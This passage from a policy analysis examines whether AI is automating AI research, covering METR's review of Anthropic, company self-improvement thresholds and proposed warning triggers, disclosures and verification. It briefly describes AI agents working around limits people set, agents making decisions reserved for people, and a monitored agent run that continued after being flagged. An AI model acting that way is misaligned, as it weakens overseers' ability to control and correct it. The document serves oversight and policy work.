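METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but warns that this figure is very uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, which is a better measure of its contribution than the headline figure of 2.

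Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace of progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour would make progress 5.4 times faster if none of it were wasted. For progress only to double, about 77% of the extra labour would have to be wasted. The staff were probably exaggerating, although a shortage of computing power could explain some of the gap.

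These autonomous runs do not amount to self-sustaining research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less through fully autonomous contributions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, summarising METR's conclusion that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

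### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its broad conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. METR concedes that the public now has to rely on its judgement much more than it should for questions this important. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish added that it was commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

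METR's researchers weren't sure how to interpret the evidence either, so a reader can't resolve this by trusting METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team. Most of the staff on the project had come to believe the figure was about 2.

The redactions matter most for acceleration. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is probably the most important finding in the report, because it is closely related to whether the loop will weaken. But METR says that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and that it isn't confident in the finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

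A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that *r* × *k* is above 1. If coding agents made every researcher twice as useful and then never improved again, progress would stay faster but would not keep accelerating. The assessment is therefore compatible with the finding by Cunningham and co-authors that the loops were too weak. Distinguishing a single step from the start of a loop requires knowing whether the pace is still rising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation on uncutnews.ch of the report's opening, includes METR's warning that some growth rates had recently risen further, so 2 might be too low. It also gives reasons why 2 might be too high. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

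### One assessment under three views

According to the assessment, self-sustaining research has not arrived on the strict view, because people still make the decisive contributions to training. A laboratory that needs people for the most important stages would stop without them. The doubled pace is relevant only because it may shorten the time until they are no longer needed.

The report supports the delegated-task view less than the phrase "well-specified tasks" suggests. The phrase describes the tests on which the models improved, not how Anthropic divides up its research. A company could double its progress on such tests without ever delegating a whole project. The more relevant finding is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Agents may finish many smaller assignments alone, but the assignments that produce a new model still need human work between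 the instruction and the result.

Anthropic's assessment is close to alarming for anyone who holds the speed-up view. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that was still short of a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The central estimate there was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that its overall speed-up exceeded 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. The uncertainty is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter, but the public version would have given readers a rather different impression. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the public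 report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning based on speed may therefore have been due while one based on the absence of people was still far from due.

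### Replies to METR

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to measure. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including its status under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has said it may soon meet that policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

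The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He adds that many people, including METR's own team, had expected much less, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The failed forecasts are a good reason to take the acceleration seriously. The extrapolation is weaker, because faster research doesn't imply that people will soon be unnecessary. Research could go five times faster and still depend on a few people for important decisions.

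Naam raises the broader doubt that benchmarks favour neat tasks over the messy ones that make up real work, because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. From June to October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark tasks predict. If the same is true at Anthropic, its models may be improving twice as fast on tests but less than twice as fast at research. METR acknowledges the problem in its opening summary, but adds that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The two errors could cancel out, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether they do.

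### The least automated stage

Some stages of research are much easier to automate than others, and an average pace for a whole company hides this difference. For example, OpenAI's agents succeed alone at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing inference code. *ZGCM-1* provides another example, from a project that covered the whole process of building a model.

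ZGCM-1 is a language model with about 7.4 billion parameters. Its developers trained it from scratch, directing groups of agents at every stage from data preparation to deployment. The agents shared working scripts, procedures and lessons from earlier debugging. Nine core contributors rated how autonomously the agents had worked. They rated autonomy higher for experimentation, monitoring and deployment than for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm, which depended more on human judgement and direction.

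The ratings are weak evidence because they come from nine people judging their own project, who may have overrated the parts they enjoyed or were proudest of. But the stages with low ratings also accounted for much of the improvement. The developers estimate that their design reached a given model quality about 4.2 times more efficiently than a comparable standard design, and break this gain down into four factors.

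| Change | Estimated gain | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Most layers look only at nearby text | 1.4 times | Architecture |
| Less precise, faster arithmetic | 1.5 times | Computer systems |
| A better rule for updating the model during training (Muon) | 1.8 times | Learning algorithm |
| A different placement of one standard component | 1.1 times | Architecture |

Architecture and the learning algorithm together account for a gain of about 2.8 times, compared with 1.5 times for the arithmetic. So if agents had handled everything else and nobody had designed these two parts, the project would have run smoothly but produced a much less efficient model.

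In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested directly whether agents can invent a learning algorithm. In their evaluation, InnovationEval, an agent tries to discover a training technique as good as SDPO, which comes from a recent paper the model has never seen. SDPO has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time on experiments.

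This test is hard because SDPO is a published success, and most human teams with the same question and budget would presumably fall short of it too. The test also covers only one technique. Even so, its result agrees with the ZGCM-1 ratings and with METR's conclusion about the most important contributions to training, and the three are based on quite different kinds of evidence.

A stage that agents do badly slows research far more when people are no longer there to do it. In the project that takes 10 days of human work and 4.5 days of AI work, suppose agents could do the human part at only a twentieth of human speed. If the people left, that part would take 200 days, and the whole project would take 204.5 days instead of 14.5. The pace of progress would fall by 93%. The laboratory would have passed Cotra's adequacy milestone, but it would be about half as fast as it was before it had any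 AI.

To stay within Cotra's 25%, the project could take at most 19.3 days without people. The agents would then have 14.8 days for work that people do in 10, so they would have to do it as well as people and at least about two-thirds as fast. If they couldn't do it at all, the project would never finish, however fast they were at the other 90%. Averages would not show this, because a laboratory whose agents are excellent at ten stages and useless at the eleventh scores higher on most measures than one whose agents are mediocre at all eleven, even though only the second could continue without people.

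The missing stage may also be less obvious than architecture, such as interpreting ambiguous results. In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute said progress could slow because AI systems can't do this by themselves, or because of shortages of computing power and new training data. Inc. Russia reports that the institute also admitted it doesn't know when or how much AI development will speed up, and that many of its figures rest on the companies' own assessments.

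A research loop with a missing stage might not stop at once. ZGCM-1's developers took much of their design from other people's published work. The Muon optimizer dates from 2024, and Google's Gemma 3 had already used the same mix of layers. Agents could draw on published ideas after people left, and progress might look normal until the good ones ran out.

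## How to word and check an autonomy requirement in a warning trigger

If research can look normal for months after people leave, a government can't rely on waiting to see whether the work stops. It needs a warning trigger that defines in advance how much human involvement an autonomous run may contain, and a way to check that a run stays within that limit. The nearest existing examples are thresholds AI companies set for themselves. Some refer to autonomy, but most test speed.

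### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. It reaches *Critical* if it can recursively self-improve, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. The leading indicator for Critical is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator, which is also enough by itself, is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must tighten security at High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

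Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026. Pistillo and colleagues quote its threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains this to mean that AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for speed and autonomy. In the September 2025 version, which Google DeepMind may have revised since, the acceleration level applies to AI that has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. The automation level applies to AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar total cost.

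| Threshold | What it requires about people | What it leaves undefined | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Nothing. It assumes that researchers are still there. | How to compare a model with an engineer | Usefulness to researchers |
| OpenAI, Critical | "Fully automated" research, but neither indicator excludes people | "Superhuman", "generational" and "several months" | Ability or speed |
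| Anthropic, accelerated progress | Nothing | How to separate AI's contribution from other causes | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Nothing | "Substantially" | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all of a team's work | Who gives the team its questions, and whether "any team" means one team or every team | Autonomy |

By Amdahl's law, research can meet a twofold speed-up threshold while people still do almost half of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and a fivefold threshold while they do almost a fifth. OpenAI could therefore meet its definition of "fully automated" research with many researchers still doing some of the work.

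The lagging indicator would also trigger late. In OpenAI's example, a generation takes four weeks at the faster pace. If "several months" means three, the company would go through about three generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before it met the definition.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online post, criticises the threshold as too permissive, impossible to measure, and self-certified. It points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in GPT-5.5's technical document. The post proposes a halt once an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) has passed two months. This threshold would be clearer, but somebody would have to build tests that take people two months. It would also measure ability on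 assigned tasks, so it could miss a large speed-up from weaker systems working with people.

OpenAI's Critical thresholds for two other dangers, biological and cyber threats, do include doing certain things "without human intervention". *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, describes the model as able to find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step". That condition is easier to meet, because a person could still choose the targets and help occasionally. The looser reading gives an earlier warning, which may be sensible for cyberattacks, but a government that copied "without human intervention" would have to decide which reading it meant.

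The 2025 framework may not last much longer. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and the Astra announcement applied it in September. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, much like the score in autoresearch. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. A token approver or a hidden hint would not change a perplexity score, but it would not measure whether research would continue without people either.

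Infobae reports some evidence on whether OpenAI's models have reached High. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, which is close to a direct test of the threshold. But the poll was small, and people may prefer a model for its convenience even if an engineer would get more done.

### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic has declared its acceleration threshold met. According to Zinner, the company first warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment filed on 10 November 2026, it stated that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met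 the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the company's expected progress while the technical document covers only one model. A warning trigger should therefore specify whether it applies to a model or a company. A speed threshold makes more sense for a company, because the pace of research also depends on the company's computing power, scaffolding and staff.

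The word "attributable" can also change whether a trigger is met. METR's central estimates in November imply that the pace of progress doubled, with AI contributing a factor of about 1.7. On those figures, Anthropic would pass a test of its total pace but not one of AI's contribution alone.

The declaration came 17 weeks after 15 July, and METR thought that models from that date might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. At twice the old pace, 17 weeks of progress would have taken nearly eight months before. Between those dates, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. That estimate doesn't rule out a speed-up of 2 times, so an official reading it couldn't tell whether the warning was already due.

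### Three runs and three triggers

Suppose a laboratory has 20 equally productive lines of research, and a government is considering three warning triggers. The strict trigger goes off when no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes the research. The delegated-task trigger goes off when AI completes an entire assigned task without a hint. The speed-up trigger goes off when AI at least doubles the speed of the whole laboratory's research.

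In the *narrow run*, an agent lowers a training script's loss below a set value without intervention, which makes one of 20 lines of research 10% more productive. In the *open run*, an agent makes training cheaper after an expert gives it two hints. Researchers in all 20 lines work with agents this way and get 2.5 times as much done. In the *AI-led line*, agents choose the questions, run the experiments and decide what to pursue, and a director signs off on each stage. That line moves six times as fast, while the other 19 continue at the same speed.

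| | Strict trigger | Delegated-task trigger | Speed-up trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow run** | No. A person wrote the specification. | Yes | No. The laboratory goes 1.005 times as fast. |
| **Open run** | No. A person set the task and gave hints. | No. The agent had two hints. | Yes. The laboratory goes 2.5 times as fast. |
| **AI-led line** | No. A person signs off. | Yes | No. The laboratory goes 1.25 times as fast. |

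The strict trigger misses every case, including a line of research that might continue well if the director left. It would warn only after the laboratory had removed its last person. The delegated-task trigger warns early, and much too early in the narrow run, because people had already done most of the thinking. But it misses the open run, which has by far the largest effect on the pace of research, unless a replay shows that the agent would have succeeded without the hints.

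The speed-up trigger detects the open run but responds late to the AI-led line. If only one line is AI-led, the other 19 keep the laboratory's overall speed-up low, and it reaches 2 only when four lines run this way. By then, agents could have been improving one part of the company's models for a long time with hardly any human input.

A late warning leaves the government less time to prepare. If a rule takes a year to write while research goes 2.5 times as fast, it will be finished after two and a half years of progress at the old pace. An early warning takes up the company's staff time and may cause delays, and officials may learn to ignore a trigger that goes off whenever an agent tunes a script.

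How early the trigger should go off depends on what it makes people do. Let *F* be the cost of acting when there was no need, *M* the loss that acting would prevent if there was a need, and *p* the probability that there is one. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a confidential report causes a loss of 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20. Requiring the report is worthwhile once *p* passes about 5%. If halting development causes a loss of 50 units and would prevent a loss of 100, *p* has to pass 33%. These numbers are invented, but evidence far too weak to justify a halt can still justify a report. A government could use an early trigger for reports and require stronger evidence before it stops anyone's research.

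### Gaming a trigger

A company that wants to stay below a trigger can leave in a token human step that the research doesn't depend on. The director of the AI-led line might approve every proposal within seconds, and the strict trigger would never go off. The company could also have a person write each weekly summary, so that agents no longer did every task.

An evaluator can test what the human step does, for instance with the deliberately flawed proposals that Pistillo and colleagues suggest. US airport security already tests screeners this way by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds. A laboratory could also let agents skip approval for a random sample of low-risk decisions. If the research is just as good without approval, an evaluator should treat the human step as absent.

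A company that wants to claim a milestone has the opposite incentive, to underreport human help. Suppose an agent fails five times, and after each failure a researcher adds a sentence of advice to the instructions. The sixth run succeeds without intervention. The company can truthfully announce an unassisted run without mentioning the five hints or the five failures.

The same company might play down human help when it talks to customers and emphasise it when it talks to regulators. Requiring one account for both audiences would make this harder. Anthropic's declaration has an advantage here because it appeared in a prospectus, and US securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors.

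Counting safety oversight as involvement would add a worse incentive. A company could avoid the trigger by assigning someone to watch the run, and a company that wanted to claim full autonomy would have to remove its safety monitors. The power to watch, pause or stop a run for safety should not count as involvement, but correcting the work or rejecting weak ideas should. Approvers can reject proposals on either safety or quality grounds, so they should record whether they rejected a proposal because it was dangerous or because it was poor research.

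A reporting trigger could combine these points as follows:

> A company must report a line of research if, in at least half of its projects completed over any 90 days, AI systems chose the questions, did the work and selected the results without hints. The power to watch, pause or stop work for safety does not count as human involvement. Human approval counts only if tests show that approvers reject flawed proposals clearly more often than sound ones. A company must also report if its research as a whole goes at least twice as fast as it would without AI, however many people take part.

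This trigger would cover the AI-led line if the director's approval is a formality, and it would cover the open run because of the speed-up. It would not cover the narrow run, where a person chose the question. The 90 days and the 50% are arbitrary. A regulator would also have to define a completed project so that companies couldn't hide AI-led projects among many tiny human-led ones.

### What companies could report

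Apollo Research's proposal would trigger a warning earlier. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the automation level, from AL0 to AL5, for each category of research task, and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. They count AI as leading from AL4 upwards, so companies would flag a line of research even if people supervise and approve the work.

The flag is needed because averages can hide such lines, even when a company reports each category separately. Suppose each of the laboratory's 20 lines has six tasks, one for each phase of research, and AI leads 30 of the 120 tasks.

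| | AI-led tasks spread out | AI-led tasks concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI leads | 25% | 25% |
| Share in each of the six phases | 25% | 25% |
| Most AI-led tasks in any one line | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Lines in which AI leads every task | 0 | 5 |

The percentages are the same in both cases, so only the flag would reveal the five AI-led lines. A company could still avoid the flag by merging an AI-led line with a human-led one, so whoever checks the report should also check how the company divides its research into lines.

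Pistillo and colleagues also propose that companies disclose how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without asking for approval. This would help show whether an agent that chooses its own research question can run experiments to investigate it. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving large training runs, and report any that an agent made anyway. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't specified which ones.

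Two further measures concern oversight: the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers, and the time from an agent's action to a human remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If 5,000 warnings arrived at once and people reviewed 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Both measures would help a government judge safety, but they shouldn't lower a system's autonomy rating.

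*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes a broader set of 14 metrics. The metrics cover how much research AI does, how fast AI progresses, and the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. No single metric is enough. For example, greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if people are also finding more defects in AI-generated work.

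| Metric | What it could add to an autonomy check |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still direct the work or mostly approve it |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether agents are taking over the choice of what to pursue |
| AI permission lists | What agents may do without asking |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to each kind of work |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from people to machines |
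| AI subversion incidents | Whether agents work around the limits people set |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, since Chan and colleagues designed the metrics for more general purposes. They suggest that companies start with researchers' time, high-stakes decisions and permission lists, which are the easiest oversight metrics to track. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. The promising metrics for these systems are high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing power and capital share. Industry-wide totals would protect trade secrets, but they would hide an AI-led line of research even more than a company average would, so officials would need the separate figures.

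California may make some of this compulsory. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the law require reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels. Anthropic publishes only company-wide shares, and if legislators copied that format, a company could comply without revealing a line of research that AI leads from start to finish.

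In its November report, OpenAI said AI laboratories should be required to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. The report covers agent use, how researchers spend their time, code changes, experiments and benchmark scores. Much of this measures activity. According to Infobae, the average OpenAI researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. That growth could come from agents that need constant correction as easily as from agents that need none. A reporting law would need to name indicators of human involvement as well as AI use.

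### Who could check the reports

Pistillo and colleagues recommend that independent organisations, government assessors or both examine what companies report. They propose that the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence set up a task force to write the reporting standard. California approved a law on independent verification organisations in September 2026, so verifiers may soon have a formal role there.

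In its work at Anthropic, METR had access to internal data and staff, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic gave to safety was dropped partway through. The verifier of a warning trigger should at least have the right to tell the government whether the trigger has been met and why, even if the company can keep the reasons from the public.

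The verifier should also choose which runs to inspect, because a sample chosen by the company might include none of the runs with undisclosed hints. If 5% of a company's supposedly unassisted runs contained such hints, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

A verifier can use computing logs to detect undisclosed attempts. If a company discloses 40 attempts that used 8,000 processor-hours, but according to the logs the project used 11,000, someone has to explain the other 3,000. The logs don't record advice given in a corridor, so the verifier also needs to interview researchers without their managers present.

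### A model disclosure

The table shows a sample disclosure for the open run, with invented entries. It covers the project that produced the result as well as the successful run, because most of the human work may have happened before that run began.

| Item | Entry | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Task specification | Full text and every earlier draft, including the budget, the measure of success and two known dead ends | Version history of the instructions |
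| Interventions | 14 in the successful run: 11 permissions, 1 repair and 2 hints, each with its wording, time and reason | Session transcripts, messages and interviews |
| Attempts | 40 started, 3 succeeded, 32 failed, and staff stopped 5, including 1 for safety | Computing logs |
| Selection | An expert chose 1 of the 3 successful results for a larger trial | Project documents and interviews |
| Scaffolding | General coding tools, plus a program for finding wasted computation that a person wrote for this task | Code repository |
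| Human hours | 62 in total: 30 on the specification, 4 on interventions, 8 on selection and 20 on scaffolding | Time records and calendars |

People spent 400 hours building the scaffolding software, and this project's share is 20 hours because it accounts for 40 of the software's 800 runs. If an announcement mentioned only the two hints, readers would probably think people had helped for just a few minutes. The 62 hours come to about 21 for each successful result.

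Companies couldn't prepare a disclosure like this for every run when tens of thousands of agents are working at once. They could prepare one for any run behind a public claim and for a random sample that the verifier chooses, and give only totals for the rest. They could publish the hours and the numbers of attempts and interventions. The specification and hints might reveal valuable research, so only the verifier would need to see them, along with the saved files needed to replay the run without its hints.
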